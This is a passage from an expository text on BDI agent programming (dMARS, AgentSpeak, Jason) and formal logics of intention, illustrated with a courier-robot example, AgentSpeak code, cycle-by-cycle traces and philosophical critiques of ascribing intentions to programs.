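d'Inverno and colleagues stress that the agents do no planning from first principles. The programmer writes every plan in advance, and the agent only chooses a plan for each subgoal when it gets to that subgoal. Pollack remarked in the panel discussion by Georgeff and colleagues that, to her knowledge, nobody had yet investigated when an IRMA agent should fill in the details of a partial plan. In dMARS the agent always does so at the last moment. It therefore chooses with its latest beliefs, but it does not look ahead. The courier robot could accept a parcel and set off while both the lift and the stairs were closed, because nothing in the cycle checks in advance that a later subgoal has a usable plan.

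### From event to intention in AgentSpeak(L)

In 1996 Anand Rao, who had worked with Georgeff on the theory of BDI agents, reduced PRS and dMARS to a small programming language, AgentSpeak(L). A plan in this language has a trigger, a context and a body. A plus sign in a trigger marks something the agent has just gained, and a minus sign marks something it has just lost. An exclamation mark means "achieve". So `+order(R)` is the event of coming to believe that someone in room R has ordered a delivery, and `+!reach(R)` is the event of acquiring the goal of reaching room R. The capital R is a variable that can stand for any room.

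Suppose the courier robot starts in the lobby with three beliefs, `holding(parcel)`, `working(lift)` and `clear(stairs)`. It has two plans for reaching a room, Lift and Stairs. Two shorter plans connect them to the rest of the job. Deliver responds to an order, and Retry responds to a failure. Text after a percent sign is a comment, which the interpreter ignores.

```
+order(R) : holding(parcel)       % Deliver: serve the customer
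    <- !reach(R); hand_over(parcel).

+!reach(R) : working(lift)        % Lift: the quick way
    <- ride_lift(R); drive_to(R).

+!reach(R) : clear(stairs)        % Stairs: a fallback
    <- climb_stairs(R); drive_to(R).

-!reach(R) : true                 % Retry: have another go
    <- !reach(R).
```

The interpreter takes one event from the queue and looks for *relevant* plans, which are those whose trigger matches the event. Matching here means *unification*, which is finding values for the variables that make two expressions identical. The event `+!reach(room12)` unifies with the trigger `+!reach(R)` if R is room12. Of the relevant plans, those whose context follows from the agent's beliefs are *applicable*. If e is the event, B the set of beliefs, and θ and θ′ are assignments of values to variables, then

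Relevant(e) = {(p, θ) : θ is the most general unifier of e and the trigger of plan p}

Applicable(e, B) = {(p, θ and θ′ combined) : (p, θ) is in Relevant(e), and the context of p under θ and θ′ follows from B}.

The second assignment is needed because a context can contain its own variables. In a building with two lifts, the context might be `working(X)`. If the robot believed only `working(lift2)`, θ′ would set X to lift2, and the robot would carry out the plan with that lift.

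The interpreter then chooses one applicable plan and makes a copy of it with the values filled in. If the event came from outside, the copy starts a new intention. If it came from a subgoal, the copy goes on top of the intention that posted the subgoal. Finally, the interpreter picks one intention and runs a single step of the plan at the top. If the step is an action, the robot performs it. If it is a subgoal, the interpreter posts a new event and the intention waits. AgentSpeak(L) handles one event and runs one step in each cycle, but under the formal rules for dMARS, the interpreter runs steps only when the event queue is empty.

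The language leaves the developer to define three *selection functions*, which choose an event, a plan and an intention respectively. In the dMARS specification, the function that chooses a plan receives only the set of applicable plans. It can select the lift over the stairs because of something in the plans themselves, such as their order, but it cannot use the robot's beliefs or its other intentions. The step that corresponds to deliberation in IRMA can thus be as simple as taking the first plan on a list.

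A later formal model of the language, *Engineering AgentSpeak(L)*, identified some omissions in Rao's account. One that remained concerns triggers such as `-!reach(R)`, the loss of a goal. Bordini and Hübner point out in *Semantics for the Jason Variant of AgentSpeak* that Rao's grammar allowed these triggers, but neither he nor those who later formalised the language explained what they meant. Jason, a widely used platform for programming agents in an extended AgentSpeak, uses them to handle failure. When a plan for achieving a goal fails, Jason suspends the intention and posts the loss of that goal as an event, so that the programmer can write a plan, such as Retry, to handle it.

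### The courier robot, cycle by cycle

An order from room 12 arrives while the robot is in the lobby. Suppose its selection functions pick the oldest event and the applicable plan that the programmer wrote first. The table shows the delivery under Jason's rules, with the top of the intention stack first. It leaves out the cycles in which the robot waits for an action to finish. The last two rows show the stack after the action has succeeded.

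| Cycle | Event selected | Plan copied to the stack | Step run | Event queue afterwards | Intention stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | `+order(room12)` | empty |
| 1 | `+order(room12)` | Deliver | `!reach(room12)` | `+!reach(room12)` | Deliver |
| 2 | `+!reach(room12)` | Lift | `ride_lift(room12)` | empty | Lift, Deliver |
| 3 | `-working(lift)` | none | none | `-!reach(room12)` | Lift (failed), Deliver |
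| 4 | `-!reach(room12)` | Retry | `!reach(room12)` | `+!reach(room12)` | Retry, Lift (failed), Deliver |
| 5 | `+!reach(room12)` | Stairs | `climb_stairs(room12)` | empty | Stairs, Retry, Lift (failed), Deliver |
| 6 | none | none | `drive_to(room12)` | empty | Deliver |
| 7 | none | none | `hand_over(parcel)` | empty | empty |

In cycle 1, only Deliver is relevant, and it is applicable because the robot believes it is holding the parcel. Its first step is the subgoal `!reach(room12)`, so Deliver waits until the robot has dealt with that. In cycle 2, Lift and Stairs are both relevant and applicable. The interpreter copies Lift because it comes first in the program, and the robot calls the lift.

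The lift does not come. Before cycle 3, its control unit reports a fault by radio, and the robot's sensing software deletes the belief `working(lift)`. The deletion is an event, but no plan has it as a trigger, so the interpreter discards it. The action `ride_lift(room12)` then returns a failure, and Jason posts `-!reach(room12)`.

Retry responds in cycle 4. The failed copy of Lift stays underneath it on the stack. Jason leaves it there so that, for example, programmers can check which plan failed, as Hübner, Bordini and Wooldridge explain in *Programming Declarative Goals Using Plan Patterns*. Retry posts the original subgoal again, and in cycle 5 only Stairs is applicable, because the robot no longer believes that the lift is working. When the robot reaches room 12, Stairs and Retry are complete. The interpreter removes them and the failed copy of Lift, and Deliver continues with its second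 step.

Retry does not refer to the stairs. The robot changes its route because its beliefs have changed. If the radio report had not arrived, Lift would still have been the first applicable plan in cycle 5, and the robot would have kept calling the broken lift and failing, without end. So in this program, an engineer can trace step by step how the belief about the lift changes what the robot does.

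dMARS already had a different way of recovering, so failure handling did not begin with Jason. A dMARS agent first tries any other branches of the failed plan's body. If none is left, it records the failed copy in the event that called for it, so that it will not retry that copy. The courier robot would therefore turn to the stairs even if it still believed that the lift was working. An observer who saw it do so might conclude that it had learned of the fault, and would be wrong.

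The outcome would also differ if the programmer had left out Retry. Bordini and Hübner specify that Jason then discards the event along with the whole suspended intention, including Deliver. The robot would stand in the lobby with the parcel. It would still believe that room 12 had placed an order, but the belief would have no further effect, because Deliver responds to the arrival of an order and no new order has arrived.

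Trying again is not always enough, because a robot cannot undo its actions as a program can undo a calculation. If the robot had driven into the lift before the doors jammed open, it would first have to reverse out. Hübner and colleagues designed these failure plans partly for such clean-up, which the programmer can put before the new attempt.

### What "activated" means

In the trace, Lift becomes an *activated plan* in cycle 2, when the interpreter has chosen it, copied it with R set to room12 and put the copy on the stack. A plan can be applicable without being activated. Stairs is applicable in the same cycle, but the interpreter does nothing with it. A plan stays activated until it finishes, fails or is dropped with its intention.

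In the dMARS specification, such a copy contains the original plan, the values of the variables, the point the agent has reached in the body, the branches it could try next and the one it is trying. It also has an identifier and a status, either active or suspended. "Active" here is narrower than "activated" in the ordinary sense. While the robot waits for the lift, dMARS would mark Deliver as suspended, although the robot has adopted it and is carrying it out by means of Lift. Georgeff and Lansky, by contrast, described everything on the PRS process stack as currently active.

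Jason's stack shows why equating the two would be a mistake. From cycle 3 until the robot reaches room 12, the stack contains a copy of Lift that will never run again. Anyone who read the stack as a list of the robot's intentions would conclude in cycle 5 that the robot intends to take both the lift and the stairs. To read the stack correctly, one also has to know which plans have failed.

Some of what a reader sees in the program is there before the robot starts, some comes into existence only while it runs, and some never plays any part in its operation:

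| In the plan library | Only at run time | Only in the comments |
|---|---|---|
| A recipe for reaching any room R by lift | A copy for room 12, and the step that it has reached | The lift is the quick way |
| A recipe for reaching any room R by stairs | The choice of that recipe in cycle 5 | The stairs are a fallback |
| The condition `working(lift)` | The result of checking it in cycles 2 and 5 | – |
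| The instruction to try again after a failure | The event `-!reach(room12)` and the intention attached to it | – |
| The trigger `+order(R)` | The order from room 12 | The point of the job is to serve the customer |

Deleting every comment would leave the trace unchanged. The robot uses the stairs as a fallback only because the plan for the lift comes first. If the programmer swapped the two plans and forgot to edit the comments, the robot would try the stairs first, while the comments would still describe them as a fallback.

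It is harder to say whether delivering the parcel is one of the robot's goals. Bordini and Hübner wanted to define exactly what it means for an AgentSpeak agent to desire or intend a state of affairs. They first defined a function that collects the goals in the triggers of an intention's plans. Applied to the stack at the end of cycle 2, it returns `reach(room12)` from the trigger of Lift. It returns nothing from Deliver, because that plan's trigger is a new belief. By this measure, the robot has the goal of reaching room 12 but no goal of delivering the parcel.

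If the programmer had used the trigger `+!deliver(R)` instead, the function would also have returned `deliver(room12)`, and the robot could have made the same journey. Whether the robot's intention contains a term for the delivery therefore depends on the programmer's style. Even with that term, the program might be unable to check that the delivery had happened, because goals in AgentSpeak are only implicit in the plans, as Hübner and colleagues note.

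### How the designers described the parts in 1998

In the panel discussion, Georgeff described the parts of a BDI agent in ordinary computing terms. A belief might be the value of a variable, a database entry or a formula of logic, and a goal might be the value of a variable or a record. He said that intentions "may simply be a set of executing threads".

The courier robot's stack fits this description. Deliver waits beneath Lift much as a procedure in an ordinary program waits for one it has called. But an ordinary call names the procedure to run, whereas `!reach(room12)` names a task and the interpreter must find a plan for it, so the same line of Deliver can lead to the lift one day and the stairs another.

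Georgeff made a stronger claim about goals. He argued that conventional software executes each subroutine without any memory of why, so it cannot recover from a failure unless the programmer has written the recovery. People who miss a train can find another way because they remember where they want to go. The courier robot only partly supports this contrast. It recovers because the programmer wrote Retry, which is the kind of explicit recovery that Georgeff associated with conventional software. But that one plan works for every room and route, because the interpreter kept `reach(room12)` when Lift failed. In dMARS the agent would recover without any such plan, which is closer to what Georgeff described.

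He also said that a goal represents a desired end state. He and Lansky had been more careful in 1987, when they defined PRS goals as desired behaviours. A goal of the form `(# p)`, such as keeping the parcel upright throughout the journey, has no end state for the robot to reach.

Milind Tambe, another member of the panel, came from research on Soar, an architecture that grew out of cognitive psychology. A Soar program selects *operators*, which resemble the plans of PRS, and drops them when their termination conditions hold. Tambe suggested that the selected operators are Soar's intentions, its goals are its desires, and its beliefs are part of its current state. He added that a selected operator restricts the further options the program considers, which is one of the roles Bratman gave to intentions. If he was right, Soar's selected operators worked like intentions in this respect, even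 though its designers had not started from Bratman's theory.

Pollack distinguished PRS from Bratman's claim that agents use their intentions to focus their reasoning. IRMA models conform to this claim by definition. Several successful PRS applications were also consistent with it, she said, but a PRS program can store intentions without using them to focus its reasoning.

Suppose the courier robot also has a plan for charging its battery, and a message telling it to charge until noon arrives while it is on its way to room 12. Because the message comes from outside, the interpreter starts a second intention without comparing it with the first. If the function that selects intentions alternates between them, the robot may drive part of the way to room 12, turn round for the charging point and then turn round again. IRMA's compatibility filter would have rejected the second plan, or the filter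 override would have sent the conflict to deliberation. An AgentSpeak programmer can also prevent the conflict, for instance by adding to the charging plan the condition that the robot is not holding a parcel. The robot would then finish its delivery first, but only because the programmer had foreseen this clash.

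## Logics of intention and their distance from the programs, 1990 to 2010

The interpreters of dMARS and AgentSpeak(L) determine when a plan goes on a program's stack, but they don't define intention in general. From 1990, researchers tried to write such a definition in logic, for both people and programs. With it, an engineer might prove that a robot always keeps an intention until it succeeds, rather than only observing that it did so in one test run.

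Most of these logics use *possible-worlds semantics*. A possible world is one complete way that things might be. For each agent at each moment, an *accessibility relation* picks out the worlds that are compatible with what the agent believes, and the agent believes p if p is true in all of them. If the courier robot has no information about the lift, the lift works in some accessible worlds and is broken in others, so the robot has no belief about whether it works. The parcel is for room 12 in every accessible world, so the robot believes that it is for room 12. Logicians can treat goals and intentions the same way, giving each its own accessibility relation. A drawback of this semantics is that an agent believes every theorem of logic, since theorems are true in all worlds, and everything that follows from its beliefs.

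### Intention as a persistent goal

The first influential definition came from Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, which appeared in 1990. They wanted principles that would serve as specifications for artificial agents and also approximate a theory of human action. In their logic each world has a single future, and the agent chooses its preferred worlds from among those it believes possible. Let F p mean that p will be true at some time, G p that p will be true from now on, and p U q that p stays true until q is. Happₐ p means that the agent is about to do action a and that p will be true afterwards. Meyer, Broersen and Herzig (2015), in *BDI Logics*, give the definition in a slightly simplified form:

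AGoal p = Pref F p ∧ Bel ¬p

PGoal p = AGoal p ∧ (AGoal p U (Bel p ∨ Bel G ¬p))

Intend p = PGoal p ∧ Bel F ∃a Happₐ p

Let p be "the parcel is in room 12". A robot has p as an *achievement goal* if the parcel gets there in all the worlds the robot prefers and the robot believes that it is not there yet. The goal is *persistent* if the robot keeps it until it believes either that the parcel is there or that it never will be. The robot intends p if it has p as a persistent goal and believes that, after some action of its own, the parcel will be there.

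Cohen and Levesque's original version also let an agent drop a persistent goal for a further reason, which they left unspecified. For example, if the robot wants to reach room 12 only to hand over a parcel, it can drop that goal when the customer collects the parcel in the lobby, even though it could still get to the room.

The definition builds intention out of belief, preference, time and action. Meyer and colleagues call this surprising, since Bratman had argued that intention cannot be reduced to other attitudes. The persistence clause captures some of the stability he described. But the logic has no account of how an agent fills in a partial plan, as when a courier who has decided to make a delivery later decides to take the lift.

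The simplified form of the last formula also counts too many things as intentions. Suppose the robot works at night and believes the sun will rise. It chooses its preferred worlds from those it believes possible, so the sun rises in all of them. Daylight is therefore an achievement goal, which the robot keeps until dawn. The robot also expects to be driving along a corridor at dawn, so it believes there will be daylight after one of its actions. The three formulas then imply that it intends the sun to rise. The formula requires only that daylight follow the action, whereas Davidson's account of acting with an intention required the right kind of causal connection.

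### Rao and Georgeff's branching worlds

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, followed Bratman and treated intention as a separate attitude. Each of their worlds is a *time tree*, with one past and a future that branches wherever the agent has a choice. Something is *optional* if it is true on at least one branch from the present and *inevitable* if it is true on all of them. There are three accessibility relations, B for beliefs, G for goals and I for intentions. Goals are desires that the agent has chosen and that are consistent with one another. If I(w, t) is the set of worlds that I picks out from world w at time t, then

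INTEND(p) is true in w at t if and only if p is true at t in every world in I(w, t).

The definitions of BEL(p) and GOAL(p) are the same, with B and G in place of I.

Every belief-accessible world must have a matching goal-accessible world with the same branches or fewer, and every goal-accessible world must have a matching intention-accessible world with the same branches or fewer. When the robot is in the lobby, one of its belief-accessible worlds might have three branches: taking the lift to room 12, taking the stairs to room 12, and going to the charging point. The matching goal-accessible world lacks the charging branch, and the matching intention-accessible world has only the lift branch. The robot intends the parcel to reach room 12 if the parcel gets there on every branch of every intention-accessible world.

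Rao and Georgeff could then define different kinds of commitment by how long an intention lasts. With d for "the parcel has been delivered", each strategy has the form

INTEND(inevitable F d) → inevitable (INTEND(inevitable F d) U X),

where X is the condition that ends the intention.

| Strategy | X | The robot keeps the intention until |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | BEL(d) | it believes that it has delivered the parcel |
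| Single-minded | BEL(d) ∨ ¬BEL(optional F d) | it believes this, or no longer believes that delivery is possible |
| Open-minded | BEL(d) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional F d) | it believes this, or no longer has delivery as a goal |

If the customer cancels the order while both routes are open, a single-minded robot carries on because delivery is still possible. An open-minded robot can give up the goal and the intention with it. Rao and Georgeff also describe an agent that is open-minded about its ends but single-minded about its means. Such a robot could abandon the delivery, but it would not reconsider the lift as long as it wanted to deliver and believed the lift was an option.

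Branching time also helps with the Little Nell problem, in which a rescuer intends to save a girl called Nell, trusts his plan, concludes that she will be safe and therefore drops the plan. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, he believes only that some branch leads to her safety. She may die on others, and none of the three strategies lets him drop an intention merely because success is possible.

Rao and Georgeff prove that a blindly committed agent will inevitably come to believe that it has succeeded. The proof combines the axiom for blind commitment with another axiom, that no intention lasts for ever. If builders bricked up both the lift and the stairs, a robot that satisfied these axioms would still eventually believe, falsely, that it had delivered the parcel.

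A robot that kept trying forever would not satisfy the logics of intention. The AgentSpeak courier that never learns that the lift is faulty is such a robot, if its intentions are the contents of its stack.

To prove that an agent will really succeed, Rao and Georgeff must also assume that its beliefs are true, including its beliefs about the future. They admit that their first theorems are less useful than one would like. The proofs never use the axiom that connects intending an action with doing it, so the results hold whether or not the agent acts intentionally.

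### The dentist and the side-effect problem

A patient intends to have a tooth filled and believes that this will hurt, but she does not intend the pain. She would look for another dentist if hers fell ill, but she would not look for another way to get hurt if the filling turned out to be painless. A logic of intention has to preserve this difference, but models based on possible worlds tend to lose it. *Pro-attitudes* (1994), a section of Wooldridge's survey of research on agents, explains that if an agent's goals are whatever is true in all its goal-accessible worlds, every logical consequence of those goals is also a goal. The patient's pain becomes a goal in much the same way if she can choose only among worlds in which fillings hurt.

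In Cohen and Levesque's logic, the patient "prefers" the pain in their technical sense, since it occurs in all her preferred worlds. She need not intend it, because the preference may not persist. Suppose she learns on Tuesday that the dentist will use an anaesthetic. The pain then no longer occurs in some of her preferred worlds, although she believes neither that she has felt it nor that she never will. The pain was therefore not a persistent goal, so she did not intend it on Monday.

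But if nobody mentions an anaesthetic, she may keep her belief until the drill starts and it hurts. Under the simplified formulas, the pain was then a persistent goal, and she believed it would follow an action of hers, so she intended it on Monday. Her intention on Monday should not depend on whether she hears about an anaesthetic on Tuesday.

Rao and Georgeff required that the pain remain unintended however long the patient believes the filling will hurt. Their logic allows this because every belief-accessible world needs a matching goal-accessible world, but there may be other goal-accessible worlds that match nothing she believes possible, such as one where the dentist fills the tooth painlessly. If an intention-accessible world matches that one, the filling happens in all her intention-accessible worlds but the pain is absent from at least one, so she intends only the filling.

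This makes it possible to describe the patient correctly, but it does not explain why she does not intend the pain. The logic also allows a patient without the painless world, who does intend the pain, and the modeler chooses which patient to describe. The solution does not cover logical consequences either. If the robot intends the parcel to be in room 12, it also intends the parcel to be in room 12 or the building to be on fire. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge that their agents intend every truth of logic.

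Meyer and colleagues report a later logic that avoids unwanted side effects by replacing the accessible worlds with a different structure. But in this logic an agent can prefer two things together without preferring either one. A patient could prefer to have her tooth filled and go home without preferring to have it filled.

### Connecting the logic to a program

Suppose an engineer has a complete copy of the courier robot's memory and wants to know whether INTEND(inevitable F d) is true of the robot. The memory contains a list of beliefs, a queue of events and a stack of plans, but no time trees and nothing labelled I. The engineer could generate trees from the program's possible runs, but would still have to decide which of them count as intention-accessible. Alechina and Logan's *Computationally grounded account of belief and awareness for AI agents* quotes a 2003 complaint by Wiebe van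 der Hoek and Michael Wooldridge that there is usually no precise relationship between these accessibility relations and "any concrete computational model". This is a practical problem for *model checking*, in which software searches a program's possible states to find out whether a formula is true of it, because the software needs the relations as input.

Wooldridge had raised the problem in 2000, in *Computationally Grounded Theories of Agency*. A logic is *computationally grounded* if its terms have an exact link to the states of an actual program. He interpreted an agent's beliefs as sets of possible states or runs of its program.

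Su, Sattar and colleagues (2005), in *Computationally Grounded Model of BDI-Agents*, offered a logic for all three attitudes, called OBDI. An agent's observations are identified with its local states, and its beliefs, desires and intentions depend on them. They also proposed a method of model checking based on *interpreted systems*, which describe each global state as a combination of the local states of all the agents and the state of their environment. The courier robot's local state might be the values of all its variables. In the standard version for knowledge, the program's own variables determine the accessibility relation, which links global states that the robot cannot tell apart because these values are the same in both. The robot knows whatever is true in every global state linked to the current one.

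Alechina and Logan argue that interpreted systems in general still ascribe too much knowledge. Suppose the robot's variables have their present values in only one of the system's global states, and that in the only state that can follow, the lift breaks down. The robot then "knows" that the lift is about to break down, although nothing in its memory concerns this. It also still knows every truth of logic. To find out what the robot knows, a model checker has to examine every global state that shares the robot's local state, although looking at the robot's memory would be enough.

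Alechina and Logan propose ascribing beliefs to an agent through a mapping A, which translates the contents of its memory in each state s into a finite set of simple statements about the world. The agent believes p in s if and only if p is in A(s). If the memory location for a temperature sensor contains 20, the mapping may yield the belief that it is 20 degrees outside. It may also translate every value above 20 into the single belief that it is warm. Two sensors that disagree can give the agent contradictory beliefs, and a broken sensor may give it none. The translation stays the same whether or not the beliefs are true, so a faulty sensor can produce a false belief. They say that goals can be ascribed in the same way.

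This removes the unwanted beliefs, since the agent believes only what the mapping yields. If a program draws conclusions, Alechina and Logan prefer to model each inference as a separate step that takes time. But the designer still supplies the mapping, and a different mapping could produce the kind of rival set of beliefs that worried McCarthy.

When a program stores its beliefs as sentences, the mapping can copy them. Alechina and Logan illustrate this with a vacuum-cleaning agent in SimpleAPL, a small BDI language. The agent has two rooms to clean and starts in room 1 with a full battery. Cleaning a room empties the battery, and the program sends the agent to room 2 to recharge. Alechina and Logan used automatic theorem provers to prove that after three rounds of the program, the agent is guaranteed to believe that both rooms are clean. It cleans one room in the first round, recharges in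 the second, and cleans the other room in the third.

Rafael Bordini and colleagues had used a similar reading of belief and intention in 2003 to check programs in AgentSpeak(F), a restricted form of AgentSpeak. As Alechina and Logan describe their work, an agent believes p if p is in its list of beliefs, and intends p if p is an achievement goal in its set of intentions. Bordini and colleagues officially adopted a logic with possible worlds, but their model checker worked with the stored terms. Alechina and Logan consider this inevitable for verifying a real agent program.

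### Intentions as entries in a database

In 2009 Yoav Shoham, the source of the light-switch example, proposed treating the revision of intentions as a database management problem. van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020), in *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, developed the proposal into a full logic. A planner decides what to do and sends its decisions to a database of beliefs and intentions, which must stay coherent. Each intention is a pair (a, t), where a is an action and t is the time at which the agent will perform it.

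The logic distinguishes *strong* beliefs, which do not depend on the agent's plans, from *weak* beliefs, which do. If the courier robot intends to ride the lift at 10:55, it weakly believes that it will then be upstairs, so it can plan to collect a letter from room 14 at 11:05. The robot need not believe that the conditions for the ride, such as a working lift, will hold at 10:55, but it cannot intend to ride the lift while believing that it will be broken. If it learns at 10:50 that the lift has failed, it has to drop that intention and the belief that it will be upstairs. It must also drop its plan to collect the letter unless it finds another way up.

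The database is coherent if the robot weakly believes that it can carry out all its intended actions together. This condition would detect the clash between charging until noon and handing over a parcel at eleven, which an AgentSpeak interpreter ignores. But van Zee and colleagues assume that the agent is already committed to any new intention the planner sends. The robot would therefore drop the delivery and accept the order to charge, whereas IRMA's compatibility filter would have protected the older plan.

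Treating intentions as database entries also simplifies the dentist case. The patient's database contains the filling at three o'clock, and the pain is only a weak belief about what will follow. But the approach raises a different problem, which Van Zee and colleagues illustrate with a household robot called Bobby. Bobby intends to buy food at time 0 and cleaning equipment at time 2, but cannot afford both. If Bobby could rob a bank at time 1, the two intentions may still be coherent. If robbery is the only way to carry out both, the database implies that Bobby will rob a bank, even if Bobby wants to avoid this at all costs. Bobby does not intend the robbery, because it is not an entry, but the robbery is not an unwanted effect of the shopping either, because it would provide the money for it.

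### What a proof of intention establishes

Suppose an engineer applies Bordini and colleagues' reading to the courier robot and proves that the robot will intend `reach(room12)` whenever an order arrives from room 12 while it is holding a parcel. The proof establishes that this term will appear among the goals on the robot's stack. Nobody could discover this fact about the program's internals just by watching the robot, because another robot could make the same journey without having that term on its stack.

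A theorem in Rao and Georgeff's logic applies to any agent that satisfies the axioms, whatever that agent contains. To use it for a particular program, an engineer would first have to say what INTEND refers to in the program and then show that the program satisfies the axioms.

Even the grounded proof does not depend on what the term means. If the engineer replaced `reach(room12)` with `g7(x3)` throughout the program and made matching changes to the motor code, the same proof would hold with the new term. Alechina and Logan's proof about the vacuum cleaner has the same limit. The agent is guaranteed to believe that both rooms are clean because its program adds that belief after each cleaning action. If its dust bag were full, the floor would stay dirty and the proof would still be correct. To find out whether `reach(room12)` is about room 12, one also has to examine how the robot's sensors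 and motors connect the term to that room, and whether anything in the program changes when the robot stops at the wrong door.

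## The objection that "intending" describes the program only from outside

With `reach(room12)` renamed to `g7(x3)`, the courier robot would behave as before. But its program would no longer seem to contain the record of an intention, so perhaps the old name did much of the work of persuading readers that the robot intends anything. This suspicion can become an argument:

1. "Activated" names a state by its place in the designer's scheme. It means that the interpreter has selected a plan, copied it and put the copy on the stack.
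2. Such a name does not show that the state has content for the program, or in other words that it is about anything as far as the program itself is concerned.
3. Intending requires content for the one who intends. A courier who intends to go to room 12 has that room in mind, whatever other people call her state.
4. So the fact that a plan is activated is no evidence that the program intends anything.

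The argument combines Drew McDermott's warning about the names in programs, Philip Agre and David Chapman's doubts about plans, William Clancey's distinction between an observer's description of behaviour and the mechanism behind it, and Mark Bickhard's claim that a state can be true or false for a designer without being so for the system. No single author puts the argument in exactly this form.

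This conclusion concerns only what activation is evidence for, so it does not follow that the program represents nothing. A shopkeeper may be honest even though the word "honest" on his sign is no evidence of it, and a program's states may likewise have content that is evident in some other way. To establish the stronger conclusion, one would have to examine how the program works and argue that nothing in it has content for the program.

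Even the weak conclusion does not quite follow from the premises, because something that fails to prove a claim can still be evidence for it. A wet pavement does not prove that it has rained, but it is evidence of rain because pavements are more likely to be wet after rain. Activation would likewise be evidence of content if the interpreter were more likely to activate plans whose terms had content for the program. But an AgentSpeak interpreter matches symbols and copies plans in the same way whatever the symbols are about, and even if they are about nothing, so the weak conclusion holds for a given interpreter.

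### McDermott's renaming test

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) criticised his fellow researchers for using "wishful mnemonics", which the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's explains as names for what a programmer would like a program to do rather than what it does. One of his examples was "GOAL". In a passage reproduced in *Wishful mnemonics* (2023), he wrote that a researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is, until proven innocent, "merely begging the question" and may mislead many people, above all himself. McDermott advised the researcher to call the loop "G0034" and see whether he could still convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding.

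*Truly Part of You*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, describes how McDermott applied the test to a program that stored "happiness is a state of mind" as a HAPPINESS node joined to a STATE-OF-MIND node by an IS-A link. If a programmer renames the second node G1073, the program records only that happiness is a G1073, which McDermott thought "looks much more dubious". The essay adds that the HAPPINESS node has nothing inside it either.

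The courier robot's program looks like this after the same treatment, with the comments removed:

```
+p1(X) : q1(a)
    <- !g7(X); m1(a).

+!g7(X) : q2(b)
    <- m2(X); m3(X).

+!g7(X) : q3(c)
    <- m4(X); m3(X).

-!g7(X) : true
    <- !g7(X).
```

Someone who knows AgentSpeak can still work out a lot from this listing. `g7` is a task, and the program has two ways of doing it. The interpreter will first try the one that requires `q2(b)`, if the programmer has set it to take plans in order. If an attempt fails, the last plan sets the task again. But nothing in the listing shows that the program concerns parcels, lifts or rooms.

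The robot therefore does better than the HAPPINESS node, which had almost no structure once its name was gone. Georgeff and Lansky's expression `(goal g)` would also pass this part of the test. If they had called it `(g22 g)`, it would still have been true exactly when g was one of the system's current goals, and the same procedures would still have depended on it. McDermott's test thus removes every sign of what an intention is about but leaves part of its role in place. He put the burden of proof on the programmer, which supports only the weak conclusion.

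Researchers still make the same complaint about BDI programs. Werner (2025), in *Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence*, remarks that the "Belief" predicate, as BDI researchers use it, is "little different than a symbolic way of indicating" what information the agent has about the state of the world. His own architecture has an information state, a strategic state and an evaluation state, partly because he wants to avoid projecting human attitudes onto animals and robots. Yet he defines the strategic state as whatever guides the agent's choices of action and calls it "intentional", a name McDermott would presumably have objected to.

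### Behaviour that only looks planned

People can misunderstand a program because of the names in its code or, if they never see the code, because of its behaviour. Agre and Chapman (1988), in *What are plans for?*, contrasted two accounts of how agents use plans. On the *plan-as-program* view, a clever planner writes a plan and a simple interpreter carries it out exactly. On the *plan-as-communication* view, which they preferred, a plan is more like a set of directions from a friend. The agent has to work out how the directions apply to the situation, and it uses them as one resource among others as it continually redecides what to do. They rejected the claim that an agent acts as it does because it has a certain plan.

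In "What Are Plans For?", Agre and Chapman raised four objections to the plan-as-program view. Constructing such plans quickly becomes computationally intractable, and unpredictable events make the plans out of date. A simple interpreter needs more detail than any planner can realistically supply. Someone also has to connect the symbols in the plan with the things in front of the agent.

This last objection bears most directly on content. An instruction such as `PUT-ON(A,B)` works only if the interpreter can tell which blocks are A and B. Agre and Chapman noted that this would be easy if every object had a bar code, but that it often takes work to pick out the right suitcase in an airport or the right turn on a highway. The courier robot's `drive_to(room12)` likewise provides only a name, and the motor code has to find the right door.

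Agre and Chapman illustrated their alternative with Pengi, a program that plays the video game Pengo. The player controls a penguin, which can kill a bee by kicking an ice cube at it. Cubes slide only horizontally or vertically, and in one example no cube is in line with the bee. The penguin can move to the left of a cube, kick it so that it slides right and stops against another cube, move above the first cube, and kick it down at the bee. A planning program might store these four steps before moving. Pengi has no plan to follow and reasons about its situation anew at each moment, though it does use ideas about what may happen next. Someone who saw the penguin make the four moves could easily conclude, wrongly, that the program contained a four-step plan.

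Pengi also has an unusual representation, *the-bee-I-am-chasing*, which can refer to a different bee from one moment to the next. A conventional program might instead use the symbol `BEE-34` for one particular bee, regardless of which bee the penguin is chasing. Agre and Chapman defined Pengi's representation by a causal relationship between the program and the bee, whereas conventional accounts assume an unexplained correspondence between symbols and objects. They wanted to explain how a program's states connect with the world, and did not object to representation itself.

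Other researchers at the time shared their criticism of planning. Chapman recalls that in 1985 several researchers independently came to think that plans are not necessary for activity and may not even be useful. In *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman contrasted the view that plans produce actions with a view from social science that plans derive from action in a particular situation. Clancey generalised the point about evidence by arguing that a pattern an observer finds in behaviour need not be stored in the mechanism that produces it.

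Matthew Ginsberg objected that a related approach, which gives a program a ready response to every situation, cannot work on a large scale because the number of responses grows exponentially. He extended this analysis to Pengi. Even if he was right, the point about evidence requires only one system that acts as if it had a plan when it has none, and the chess program that seemed to love its queen is an example.

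A BDI program, however, does contain plans. Agre and Chapman mentioned Georgeff and Lansky's work as an example of "reactive planning", a phrase they considered a contradiction in terms. They thought that most systems of this kind amounted to an interpreter with a plan library supplied from outside, which is a fair description of dMARS. The plan-as-program view is also literally true of the courier robot, which rides the lift because its stack contains a copy of Lift. The denial that agents act because they have plans is therefore wrong about this robot, though it may be right about people. Agre and Chapman's argument still shows that nobody could have established the robot's reason for taking the lift merely by watching it.

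### Intentions defined without looking inside

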